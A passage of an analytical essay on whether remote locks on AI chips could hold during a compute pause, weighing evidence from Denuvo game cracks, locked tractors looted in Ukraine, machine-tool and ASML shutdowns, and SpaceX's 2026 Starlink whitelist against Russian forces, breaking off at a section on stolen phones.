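The Denuvo curve understates how long chip locks would hold if each chip takes fresh work to unlock, as Petrie intends, but overstates it if the attackers are much richer than the people who broke Denuvo and gave their work away.

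### Denuvo in 2026

Volckmann's sample ends in 2022, and his curve no longer fits new games. Pirated copies of Resident Evil Requiem appeared within hours of its release in early 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo*, followed by release-day copies of Crimson Desert and Life is Strange: Reunion. Pirated copies had previously taken weeks or longer to appear.

These quick copies used what crackers call a bypass, which leaves the lock in the game but gets around it. A full crack, which removes the lock, also came sooner than before. Ganesan (2026), in *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release*, reported one in under 40 days, when several months had been usual. The cracker claimed that each game now took about two weeks.

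Older games were broken as well. UNIAN's *Хакери вперше "зламали" всі ігри з сумнозвісним Denuvo, але є нюанс* (2026) reports that every Denuvo game had been broken by 27 April 2026, though many only by a bypass. Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, makes an exception for a few virtual-reality titles. The claim rests largely on a list kept by members of a piracy forum, but they have good reason to notice any game that is still unbroken.

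UNIAN lists Marvel's Midnight Suns, released in December 2022, and Dragon's Dogma 2, released in March 2024, among the last games to be cracked. Their locks held for more than three years and about two years respectively, which is long enough for Buterin's pause. Nobody outside the piracy scene knows how hard people tried to break them.

The way these last locks were broken matters more for chips than how long they had lasted. The calculation above assumes that locks fail one by one. In 2026 a single advance opened many games at once, including some that had resisted for years. A regulator who had studied Denuvo's first decade would expect to lose control of locked chips gradually, and might plan inspections around that. The regulator could instead lose control of most of them in a couple of months.

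Irdeto, Denuvo's owner, responded in several ways. In April, VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* relayed reports that NBA 2K25, NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns now needed an authorisation that expires after 14 days and that the player must renew online. This is the closest parallel in games to a chip that needs weekly signatures, and early reports described it as impossible to bypass. According to *Denuvo, 2K Games Add 14-Day Online Check-Ins To Counter Piracy*, someone claiming to represent the bypass group soon said that updated pirated copies ran regardless. Nobody seems to have confirmed that independently. Either way, paying customers who take a portable computer on a long trip may find that their game will not start.

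Irdeto also strengthened the lock. According to GSMinfo's *Microsoft готує новий захист Windows 11* (2026), a new version used on Star Wars: Galactic Racer in October 2026 held at first, but was bypassed by the end of the month and reportedly fully cracked in November. Crackers also removed Denuvo from Phantom Blade Zero less than a month after its release, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. The typical time to a crack may be longer, because these are prominent games and the press has little reason to write about locks that hold. But several weeks is now a good result for a major release, whereas on the old curve about 85 percent of locks lasted at least four weeks.

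The company has also gone to court. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported the lawsuit in September, and eTeknix says that Irdeto has asked for subpoenas to Discord, Reddit and Valve, the owner of Steam, to identify the crackers. Lawsuits may deter individuals, but they would do little against a state unlocking chips for its own use.

The lock could regain some of its effectiveness in 2027, when Microsoft plans to release a feature that lets a program check whether a Windows computer meets a set of security requirements. A game could then be set to run only on computers that meet them. GSMinfo reports that this could obstruct the common bypasses, although Denuvo has not said it will use the feature.

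Bypassed copies can also expose pirates' computers to serious security risks, and some run badly. Full cracks avoid most of these problems. In one YouTuber's comparison, which Ganesan describes, the fully cracked Resident Evil Requiem ran about 5 percent faster than the bypassed copy and used up to 2 gigabytes less video memory. Irdeto has long denied that Denuvo slows games down. If the comparison is right, paying customers now have the worse product, the outcome that opponents of remote locks fear.

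### Unlicensed office software

The standard figures for business software measure the share of copies that are unlicensed, not how long copy locks take to crack. They come from BSA, a trade association of software companies, which has worked with the market research firm IDC since 2003 to estimate this share for software on personal computers. BSA's *Security Threats Rank as Top Reason Not to Use Unlicensed Software* gave 42 percent for 2011 and 43 percent for 2013. Later estimates were 39 percent for 2015 (BSA, 2016) and 37 percent for 2017 (BSA, 2018).

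BSA's members sell the software being copied, and a high figure helps the association argue for stricter enforcement. BSA also urges companies to adopt formal programmes for managing their licences, a market some of its members might profit from. Still, the work behind the figure is substantial. DW's *Unlicensed software a cyberthreat* reports nearly 23,000 survey responses for the 2017 estimate, which covered more than 110 countries and regions. BSA would also have had little reason to publish a decline if its surveys had not shown one.

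A bigger problem is that people can use unlicensed software without breaking a lock. A firm that buys ten licences and installs the program on fifteen computers is using five unlicensed copies, but the program may have had no lock, or one that only displayed a warning. So 37 percent is not the share of locks that people defeated. The denominator is also wrong, because it includes everybody who would have paid anyway.

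Between 2011 and 2017, when activation checks were already routine, the unlicensed share fell by only five percentage points. It rose in 2013, which BSA attributed to the growing share of PCs in emerging economies, where unlicensed use was most common. Locks may have prevented a larger rise, but they did not make unlicensed software rare. They probably work best on large companies, which have auditors, contracts and a reputation to lose, and would be taking a legal risk for a modest saving. An AI laboratory that bypassed chip locks during a compute pause would face the same legal risk for a much greater reward.

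### What data would settle it

For games, most of the evidence already exists but is scattered. Somebody would have to list every Denuvo release since 2014, with the dates of its first bypass, its first full crack and, if it happened, the publisher's removal of the lock. Recording the version of the lock each game used would show whether locks fail individually or a whole version at a time. Including the releases of 2023 to 2026 would give a rate in place of the handful of famous cases above. Estimates of the hours crackers spent, including on games they gave up on, would help to separate locks that are hard to crack from locks that few people tried to crack.

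Office software would need a different count, the number of unlicensed copies that run because someone defeated a lock rather than because a customer exceeded a licence. Microsoft and other makers may be able to estimate this from their own activation records.

Neither count would show how the time and money needed to unlock chips change with the number of chips. Measuring that would require a test in which a well-paid team attacks a batch of locked chips and reports both for each chip.

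## Looted tractors and relocated machine tools

Heavy machinery is a closer parallel to AI chips than video games are, because a thief can't download a working tractor the way he can a cracked game. The best-known case of a remote lock defeating thieves comes from the war in Ukraine, and most of what people know about it comes from one unnamed man.

### The theft from Agrotek

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the following weeks soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership there owned by a firm called Agrotek. CNN first reported the theft on 1 May. According to Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, the soldiers first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 pieces of machinery worth nearly $5 million. Rival groups came in the morning and the evening. A camera recorded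 one of the trucks they used, which had a white "Z" painted on it and appeared to be military.

Some of the machines went only as far as a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where their GPS equipment tracked them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. CNN's source said the looters there "could not even turn them on" because someone had locked the harvesters remotely. CNN describes the source as a Ukrainian businessman in the area and withheld his name for his safety.

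Most other outlets retold this, but DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) added some evidence of its own. The dealer had posted on Facebook several times over two months about the theft, which included John Deere harvesters and equipment from the Swedish firm Väderstad. Väderstad commented on the posts that the machines had been locked remotely, but DW does not make clear whether the firm meant only its own products. Väderstad makes seed drills and cultivators that tractors pull, so a lock would presumably act on their electronic controls rather than on an engine.

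The story *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022), in the British magazine Farmers Weekly, includes a video of tractors and combines on lorries under police escort. According to the Ukrainian caption, that theft took place in the Donetsk region, so the video does not confirm the Melitopol account, but it suggests that looters took machinery elsewhere too.

| Claim | Support apart from CNN's contact |
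|---|---|
| Looters took machinery from the dealership | The dealer's own Facebook posts |
| They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million | None |
| Someone locked machines remotely | Väderstad's comment |
| The looters tried to start the harvesters in Chechnya and failed | None |
| Consultants in Russia were trying to get past the lock | None |

The theft is therefore well established and the remote lock is probable, but the failed attempt to start the harvesters is less certain. The contact was in Melitopol, hundreds of miles from Zakhan Yurt, and CNN does not explain how he knew. Somebody may have told him, or he may have inferred it from data the machines were still sending. He also spoke only of harvesters, although CNN's opening lines extend the claim to all the equipment that went to Chechnya. CNN did not say how many of the 27 stolen machines went there, so the number stopped by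 a lock is unknown.

### Who sent the command

CNN does not say who sent the disabling command, and other accounts differ. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, and The Washington Times (2022) credit the dealership. The headline of Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credits the manufacturer. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), in the security magazine CSO, credits "unidentified Ukrainians" in its opening and the dealership further down. The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of Deere's locks, credits the dealership in *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"* (2022), on his site Pluralistic, but CSO quotes him on "the tool that Deere used".

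These versions all seem to go back to the same CNN report, so they don't corroborate one another. The Drive (2022) noticed that the reports named no one and questioned Deere, but had received no answer when it published. DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022) reports no answers from the major manufacturers either.

Deere's own documents are consistent with either the dealer or Deere having disabled the tractors. John Deere's *MyJohnDeere™ Privacy Notice Annex A* (2018) describes JDLink, which connects a small gateway on the machine to Deere's servers over the mobile network. A dealer can use it to read fault codes and update component software without visiting the machine, and Deere advertises these remote updates. Someone who can change a machine's software remotely could presumably also stop it from starting. The dealer had that access, and Deere runs the system that provides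 it.

The 2018 description does not list a command for stopping an engine, however. Bobcat, by contrast, sells its remote stop as a feature. John Deere's *JDLink™ Subscription Terms & Conditions* (2020) allows the company to cancel the data service if someone uses it without permission on a stolen device. That would cut the data link, apparently without affecting the engine, and nobody could then use the link to send a stop command.

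The dealership is more likely than Deere to have sent the disabling command. It owned the machines, knew about the theft at once, and probably had the tools. Deere may have helped, or sent the command itself at the dealer's request. Outsiders can't be sure unless the dealership or Deere publishes its records.

CSO attributes the lock to VIN-locking, named after the vehicle identification number, which lets only authorised technicians enter the codes needed to work on a machine's internal network. This might explain why the looters could not easily undo the lock, but not how a command from Ukraine reached a machine on its way to Chechnya.

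### What the command needs to arrive

A command sent over JDLink works only if the gateway has power, a working modem and an active SIM card, and the machine is within range of a mobile network that accepts the card. The machine's control unit must also be intact and carry out the command. Deere does not guarantee coverage, and its 2020 terms say that a subscription lasts two years and does not renew automatically.

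Several of these conditions were probably met in the Melitopol case. The Ukrainian-language version of the agreement (John Deere, 2018) covers both Ukraine and Russia, so the machines stayed in the service area when they crossed the border. Unsold machines could well have been online, since *John Deere's digital security*, in the South African magazine Farmer's Weekly, describes several series of large Deere tractors as coming with JDLink and a free first year of communication. If the GPS positions arrived over JDLink, at least one machine had a working link in Zakhan Yurt.

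A disable command is fail-open, so machines out of coverage would have kept working until they reconnected and received it. A signature-gated chip does not have that weakness.

An immobiliser would be a simpler explanation than a remote lock for engines that do not start. According to Farmer's Weekly, Deere tractors sold in Britain and Ireland have one, so another Deere key will fit the ignition but not start the engine. If the Melitopol machines had something similar and the looters lacked the right keys, no remote command was necessary. But the looters most likely drove the harvesters onto the trucks, in which case the keys worked in Melitopol and something changed later. Väderstad's comment also supports a remote lock.

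### How secure Deere's controls are

Looters with time and help might still have got the machines running. In August 2022 a security researcher showed that someone in possession of Deere equipment can open its digital locks. *A new jailbreak for John Deere tractors rides the right-to-repair wave* links this finding to farmers' wish to repair their own machines. The Russian consultants may also have had earlier work to build on. American farmers had already been buying cracked copies of Deere's diagnostic software from Ukraine, according to both CSO and DW, so people in the region had worked on Deere's systems before the war.

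Attackers could also try to gain control of the remote link. Doctorow argues that Deere's security is so poor that moderately skilled hackers could get hold of whatever tool disabled the stolen tractors. John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, told CSO that attackers would have to break into one of the big manufacturers and then go farm by farm, an inefficient way to damage a country's agriculture. On the whole, he thinks being able to track and disable stolen equipment is a good thing.

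Fulton is probably right that the manufacturer is the main target, but the second half of his argument is doubtful. An attacker who controlled the central update system might reach many farms at once. Also, under the 2020 terms, all Deere dealers can see a machine's diagnostic data until the owner restricts it. Seeing fault codes doesn't mean they can stop an engine, and neither Doctorow nor Fulton had evidence that anyone had hijacked Deere's link to disable tractors.

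### How much Melitopol proves

CNN's contact said that the consultants were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves would make some money even if they sold the harvesters for parts. No later public account seems to establish whether the lock was bypassed or the harvesters were sold for parts. CSO's article, published almost four weeks after CNN's, still described the machines' situation as of 1 May.

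The public record covers a short period. The occupation began in early March and the looting took weeks, so the lock had held for less than two months when CNN reported it, and possibly for only a few days. That is unremarkable, since most of the Denuvo locks in Volckmann's study lasted at least as long.

The number of machines also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If one person locked the harvesters with the same tool, and one group of looters tried to start them, this was one trial. One success in one trial is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any true success rate above 5 percent. If 27 locks had each withstood a separate attack, the lower bound would be about 90 percent (0.05^(1/27) ≈ 0.895). The evidence is much closer to a single trial, because whatever opened one harvester would probably have opened the next.

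The case is also famous because the lock worked. DTN cites estimates that Ukraine had 130,000 tractors and 28,000 combines before the war. Nobody has published how many of these machines looters took, how many of the stolen ones had a remote lock, or how many of those ran anyway.

The looters were also much less prepared than the people a chip lock has to stop. They seem to have discovered the lock only after moving the machines across a border, and they could still make money from the parts. A company that expected a compute pause would have years to prepare.

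In one respect, the tractor lock had a harder task than Buterin's lock would. Agrotek wanted its property back and, as far as anyone knows, did not get it. A compute pause only requires the chips to stop computing, so a chip broken up for parts would count as a success.

Agrotek or Deere could probably resolve the main uncertainties. Their records should show who sent the command, when, to which machines, and whether each one confirmed it. Deere might also see whether the stolen machines contacted its servers again. Investigators could look for the serial numbers of machines that stayed offline in Russian sales listings and repair records. To estimate how often such locks work, somebody would have to trace every stolen machine that received a disable command in the same way, including those that never made the news.

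### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Modern machine tools cut metal to fine tolerances under computer control, and governments restrict exports of the best models because they can also make parts for missiles and uranium centrifuges. Some makers, including the German-Japanese group DMG Mori, offer a relocation lock. If a sensor detects that the machine has moved, the machine will not run again until the maker or its agent unlocks it, normally after checking where it is.

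Unlike the tractor lock, the machine-tool lock needs no mobile signal when the theft happens, because the machine itself detects the move. In that respect it is closer to a signature-gated chip. It can also inconvenience honest owners, since a factory that only rearranges its floor may have to wait for the maker's permission to resume work.

Rhodus Intelligence, a research group that studies Russian arms production, reported in 2024 that Russian missile makers relied heavily on imported machine tools. That is a serious failure of export controls, but not necessarily of relocation locks. Many of the tools may never have had a lock, and a lock does not stop a factory from using a tool it bought legally years ago and never moved. To demonstrate circumvention, an investigator would have to show that a tool had a lock, that someone moved it without the maker's approval, and that it ran afterwards.

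### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

The most valuable machines reported to have a remote lock are used to make chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer, the chipmaker TSMC, had ways to disable their most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. The machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and only ASML makes them. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely.

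The ASML lock is weaker evidence than Melitopol, because nobody is known to have used it against an occupier. The lock may also matter less for ASML's machines, which need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. An invader who captured a working factory would struggle to keep them running even without a remote shutdown, so the lock would mainly make them stop sooner. An AI chip can run for years without any help from its maker, so stopping it would depend much more on the lock.

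## Cutting off Russian Starlink terminals in February 2026

In February 2026 SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet network, refused service to Russian troops who were using smuggled terminals in occupied Ukraine. The refusal happened in the network, so the troops had no lock on the device to break, unlike people holding a locked tractor or machine tool. This is the best-documented success of remote disabling, because soldiers on both sides described it as it happened and outsiders could see the drop in traffic.

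### Place, speed and account

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna that exchanges signals with satellites in low orbit. The network needs a terminal's approximate location to serve it, and can calculate its speed from changes in position. SpaceX also has the terminal's identity number and linked account, so it can refuse service based on location, speed or identity.

| Ground for refusal | Whom it stops | Whom it misses | Who may lose service by mistake |
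|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Anyone inside a blocked area | Russian troops in occupied Ukraine, if the area stays open | Ukrainian troops inside a blocked area |
| Speed | Operators of fast drones | Troops with terminals on the ground | Ukrainian operators of fast drones |
| Account | Anyone not on the list of approved terminals | Russians using a terminal that a Ukrainian registered for them | Ukrainians who have not registered yet |

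SpaceX had long used geofencing, which blocks service by location. Starlink did not work inside Russia, but it did work in a sizable part of occupied territory, partly at Ukraine's request, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*. Ukrainian troops rely on the network all along the front, where The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes a wide "gray zone" in which the two armies' positions are often mixed together. Geofencing therefore could not have cut off the Russian troops there without also cutting off Ukrainian ones.

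The accounts did not show that the users were Russian either. According to The Insider, traders imported terminals through third countries and activated them in the names of front people there, so SpaceX's records would have shown an ordinary foreign customer. Thubron writes in *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* that thousands of terminals were smuggled through the black market in Central Asia. In February 2024, when Ukrainian military intelligence accused Russian forces of using Starlink, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that to the company's knowledge nobody had sold any terminals to Russia, directly or indirectly.

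Russian use kept growing. Naber (2026), in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*, reports that a shop in the occupied city of Kreminna sold terminals to soldiers from 2024. A Ukrainian reconnaissance operator told Naber that by late 2025 his unit was finding them at virtually every Russian position. If the Ukrainians destroyed one, the Russians replaced it by the next morning. A blacklist would have had the same problem, since SpaceX would have had to identify each new terminal after the Russians had begun using it.

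### The speed limit and the whitelist

Russian units began fitting Starlink terminals to cheap plywood-and-foam drones in November 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). The connection let pilots steer in real time, far beyond the drones' usual range, and made the drones hard to jam. In January 2026 these drones hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front. On 27 January drones struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. The Insider says the attackers reportedly used Starlink, but an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister thought another radio link more likely.

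Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then took evidence to Musk, and they agreed on a staged plan. *Elon Musk moves against the Russians in Ukraine* dates the first stage, a speed limit, to the last days of January. Terminals lost their connection above 90 kilometres an hour, according to The Insider, while The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* gives a range of 75 to 90, just below the cruising speed of the Russian strike drones. A limit like this applies to both armies, and in October 2026 Ukraine's own drones lost their links above certain speeds, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

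On 1 February Musk announced that the steps against Russian use seemed to have worked. On 2 February Fedorov announced a bigger step, a whitelist under which SpaceX would disconnect every terminal in Ukraine that its owner had not registered. Soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battlefield management system. Civilians and companies could register through Diia, the state's online services portal, or in one visit to a public service centre.

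The mass cutoff followed two or three days later. Russian bloggers began reporting outages on 4 February, and one channel wrote the next day that terminals had started failing in large numbers the previous evening. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 5 February, Musk reposted the Ukrainian government's registration guide. Later that day, Fedorov said that the first batch of registered terminals was working and the Russian ones were blocked.

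SpaceX had always been able to refuse service to individual terminals, but for two years it lacked a way to tell who was using each one, and perhaps the will to find one. The whitelist shifted the work of identification from SpaceX to legitimate users, who had to prove that they were entitled to the service.

### What the traffic measurement shows

The most often quoted figure, a 75 percent fall in Starlink traffic, comes from Doug Madory, who directs internet analysis at the network analytics firm Kentik. According to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*, statistics from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, also show a sharp drop on 4 February. Traffic then stayed at about 25 to 30 percent of its earlier level.

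Madory measured the volume of data passing over Starlink in all of Ukraine, including data used by Ukrainian soldiers, hospitals, schools and households. Traffic volume doesn't directly measure the number of terminals, since one drone team streaming video can use more data than dozens of people sending messages. The figure therefore doesn't show that Russia lost three quarters of its terminals, or that three quarters of the terminals in Ukraine were Russian.

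If the entire fall in traffic was Russian, Russian troops had been using two to three times as much data as all the Ukrainian users who stayed connected, which is hard to believe, though not impossible. Unregistered Ukrainian users must account for some of the fall, but if they had accounted for most of it, traffic should have recovered over the following weeks as they registered. The figure also depends on how analysts assign traffic to countries, which is harder for satellite connections than for cable, especially when a terminal's account was opened in another country.

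Militarnyi suggests that the lack of recovery may mean Russia found no way round the block. It also makes a large-scale return unlikely. But if Russia were using a few hundred terminals again, the increase would be indistinguishable from ordinary weekly variation, and that many terminals could matter a great deal on drones.

Fedorov gave a more direct measure, saying that the number of Russian video streams from the front had fallen elevenfold, or by about 91 percent, according to dev.ua's *Starlink traffic in Ukraine dropped by 75% after terminal verification*. If he is right, the cutoff was close to complete for the use that mattered most, but he is a minister describing his own policy, and outsiders can't check his claim.

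### Did it change the fighting?

Russian accounts confirm that the terminals stopped working. Alexander Sladkov, a pro-war correspondent, wrote that control over parts of the front had fallen back to its 2022 level. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues report in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been ‘cut off’* that the blogger Boris Rozhin said there were no alternatives for the moment. These writers support the war and had no reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success, although some may have wanted to embarrass the Russian generals.

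Russia's deputy defence minister Alexei Krivoruchko said that losing the terminals had not affected the intensity or effectiveness of the country's drone forces. The head of military communications, Valery Tishkov, said that only individual units had used them, mainly to mislead the enemy. Kitachayev (2026) reported in The Moscow Times that a servicewoman said at a televised meeting in March that special communications were working excellently. Even pro-war channels dismissed the ministry's statements as stale public relations.

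Most Russian military channels take a more moderate version of the Russian view, putting Starlink's share of their communications at around 10 percent, according to the newsletter Events in Ukraine. That estimate could be true even if Russians produced much of the lost traffic, since a small share of units streaming drone video would use most of the data.

At the other extreme, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, said that Russian command and control had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. Several officers at the front did not see this. Arsen Dmytryk, chief of staff of the Azov Corps, told The Kyiv Independent that there was no noticeable effect for now. An officer of the 28th Mechanized Brigade had not seen the lack of Starlink prevent a single assault, and a deputy battalion commander of the 38th Marine Brigade said that attacks had slowed but not stopped.

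These officers were speaking in the first days, but what they saw also has a good explanation. According to The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, Russian assaults by small scattered groups hardly need Starlink, and many Russian drones near the front are steered through fibre-optic cable. Long-range strikes depend on Starlink much more. The Institute for the Study of War noticed that Rubikon, Russia's main drone centre, stopped publishing the locations of its strikes after 4 February, and took this as a sign that the campaign was suffering.

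The Insider cites Ukrainian General Staff reports of 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. The drop does not show a collapse in fighting, because the average for January and February was about 180 a day. The first of February was unusually violent, and the following week was roughly normal.

Ukraine also advanced. One calculation from the Institute for the Study of War's data gives a gain of more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, while a more conservative estimate gives 49. Wilk and Żochowski (2026), in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, note that some Ukrainian sources disputed the gains. NATO officials linked the advance to the cutoff, but Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area. On 10 February, Russia's censor began slowing Telegram, which many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone footage, making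 the effect of the Starlink cutoff harder to isolate. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, concluded that the two losses together would cause inefficiency but not the collapse of command.

Estimates of the effect on drones are more modest. *Russian Drone Attacks Drop 15% Due To Starlink Cutoff* (Low, 2026) reposts a Wall Street Journal report that drone surveillance and attacks fell by as much as 15 percent. The Ukrainian commander Andriy Biletsky thought Russian strikes had become 20 to 40 percent less effective. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, gives the same range for drone attacks near the front, possibly based on his estimate. The lock therefore seems to have worked almost completely on the terminals but only partly impaired the army that used them. According to Naber, Russian shelling had increased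 again by mid-February, though mostly against positions the Russians had mapped long before.

### Ukrainians who lost their connection

The whitelist also cut off some of the Ukrainian forces it was meant to protect. Tetiana Chornovol, a Ukrainian combat officer, wrote that the shutdown had left two of her positions without communication until her unit brought in another system. Beskrestnov acknowledged that soldiers who had not submitted lists of their privately bought terminals were having problems. The Insider estimates that Ukraine had about 200,000 Starlink terminals, of which only half had come through official channels.

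Registering did not restore service at once. Fedorov said SpaceX and the ministry were updating the list once a day and asked people whose terminals were still off to wait. A soldier who registered just after an update could therefore be offline for almost a full day, even if nobody made a mistake. The ministry was working on submitting the data in real time.

Nobody seems to have published how many Ukrainian terminals lost service, or for how long. Militarnyi reports that the military described minor interruptions for some users. If 1% of legitimate terminals lost service, that would still be 1,000 to 2,000 terminals, some of them at positions under attack.

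The cutoff came only two or three days after Fedorov's announcement. A longer grace period would have spared most of these users, but it would also have spared the Russians and given them more time to find Ukrainians willing to register terminals for them. Fedorov could have avoided this trade-off only by collecting the registrations quietly before announcing that they would matter.

### How much access Russia regained

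Russian forces could regain access by getting terminals onto the whitelist. Russian agents advertised for Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names for money. They also pressured the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war to register them, according to Militarnyi. Ukraine treats such registration as a crime if Russian forces use the terminal to direct fire or control strike drones. When investigators identify someone who has done this, the authorities block and blacklist every terminal that person has registered.

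The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detained three more russian agents who registered Starlink terminals for ruscists* describes a deserter who registered an account for a Russian handler and then drew in ten acquaintances. That is perhaps eleven terminals from one recruit. At that rate, Russia would need about 450 recruits to restore 5,000 terminals, and all of them would have to avoid being caught. False registration could keep a few important units online, but it would not work well for reconnecting a whole army.

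Ukrainian forces tricked Russian units that were desperate to register their terminals into revealing their positions and, in some cases, donating money to Ukrainian units. By 13 February a Russian blogger was telling readers that there was no way to activate the terminals and that they should look for other means of communication.

Some Russian terminals worked again after the cutoff, but the whitelist was still largely working nine months later. In June 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Ukrainian forces had destroyed a group of Russian drone boats off the Odesa region, all carrying illicit Starlink terminals, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia is Fitting its Drone Boats With Illicit Starlink Terminals* (2026). Yevhen Lasiichuk, commander of Ukraine's 7th airborne corps, said in an interview with the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, *Росіяни хитрі. У ДШВ розповіли, чи використовує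 ворог Starlink на фронті*, that Russians still managed to use Starlink at the front, but not on a mass scale. In November Reuters' *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* still described Moscow as lacking access to SpaceX's systems.

The substitutes were poor at first. Russian units went back to radios, field telephones and cable. They also tried Gazprom's satellite terminals, which rely on five satellites in high orbit that mostly serve civilian customers, according to Euromaidan Press' *It’s ass* (2026). For long-range drones, they relayed signals from drone to drone and, as before, used SIM cards from Ukrainian mobile operators.

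Rassvet, a Russian network of low-orbit satellites, is a more serious replacement. Russia launched 32 of the satellites in March and July 2026, while Starlink has more than 10,000. Ukrainian military intelligence says that 30 work and that they cover Ukraine for no more than 40 minutes at a time, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia developing new satellite communications system for military use, HUR says*. Mykola Zientsev, a Kyiv security expert, is more worried and counts at least two good windows a day of more than an hour each, according to UNN's *Russia is already using its Starlink equivalent, "Rassvet," over Ukraine*. His figures guarantee coverage for only a little over 8 percent of the day, but an attacker who can choose when to launch doesn't need coverage the rest of the time.

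In early December, Ukrainian intelligence said it had found equipment for Russia's Rassvet satellite network in a Russian strike drone, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations*. By then Russia had put a third batch of Rassvet satellites into orbit, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*.

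A Ukrainian drone operator expected the cutoff to give Ukraine an advantage for a few weeks, a brigade commander cited by the Institute for the Study of War expected about six months, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung thought Russia would find no adequate replacement for three to five years. Nine months after the cutoff, Russia had a partial substitute for some drones and nothing comparable for ordinary troops. The six-month forecast therefore looks too pessimistic for Ukraine, and it is too early to judge the longest one. Russian drones that fly on Rassvet can still hit people, even though they have not circumvented SpaceX's lock.

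### Scam compounds in Myanmar

SpaceX had used a simpler form of network refusal a few months earlier. Criminal gangs in Myanmar defraud people abroad from large compounds near the Thai border, many of which got their internet from Starlink. In October 2025 Myanmar's military raided one of them, KK Park, and seized 30 terminals, according to Arab News' *SpaceX says ‘disabled’ 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025). Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, then announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 terminals "in the vicinity of" suspected scam centres. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* noted that it was unclear when SpaceX had disabled them.

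Starlink had no licence to operate in Myanmar, so Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*, quoting Ars Technica, raises the question of why any terminals there had service. SpaceX probably used location to choose which terminals to disable, so some may have belonged to neighbours who had nothing to do with the gangs. Those neighbours had no legal right to the service, but in a country at war they may have had no other connection.

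SpaceX's October action in Myanmar also did not end the gangs' use of Starlink. In November the US Department of Justice issued seizure warrants for terminals in scam compounds and indicated that SpaceX should disable them, according to Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*. Either the October action had missed some terminals or the gangs had obtained new ones. A blocklist has to be updated for as long as its targets can buy more devices. In Ukraine a new terminal doesn't work until somebody registers it, which is the main advantage of a whitelist over the blocklist used in Myanmar.

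### What would show that a whitelist lasts

The record covers only ten months, one whitelist and one adversary. Ten months is already longer than many Denuvo locks lasted, and the opponent here is much richer, but it is less than the one to two years that Buterin wants for a compute pause.

The most useful number would be the monthly share of captured Russian drones and positions that have a working Starlink terminal. Ukrainian forces recover a lot of this equipment and examine much of it. If the share stays near zero, the whitelist is working. If it rises, the Russians are getting better at registering terminals, and total traffic figures would probably not show this until late.

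SpaceX and the Ukrainian ministry could also report how many false registrations they discover each month and how long each terminal worked before they blocked it. Both figures affect how many terminals Russia has working at once. If Russia gets 50 terminals a week onto the list and each lasts four weeks, it has about 200 working at any time, or 2,600 if each lasts a year. The same records should show how many legitimate users lost service and how long they waited to get it back.

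Rassvet, Russia's own network, will make later data harder to interpret. As it improves, fewer Russian units will seek Starlink access, and the whitelist will appear to hold better because fewer people are trying to get around it. Arrests of people who register terminals for Russia are probably the best public sign of how much effort Russia is still putting into getting access.

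## Stolen phones: network blacklists and activation locks

One company and one ministry cut off Russia's Starlink terminals, but a stolen phone can connect to any of about 800 mobile operators, each of which decides for itself whether to refuse it. Many phones also have an activation lock, which the maker runs and which works whatever the operators do. Operators have shared blacklists since 1996, and activation locks began to spread widely in September 2013, so both have a long record of use against thieves.

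### How a phone gets onto the blacklist

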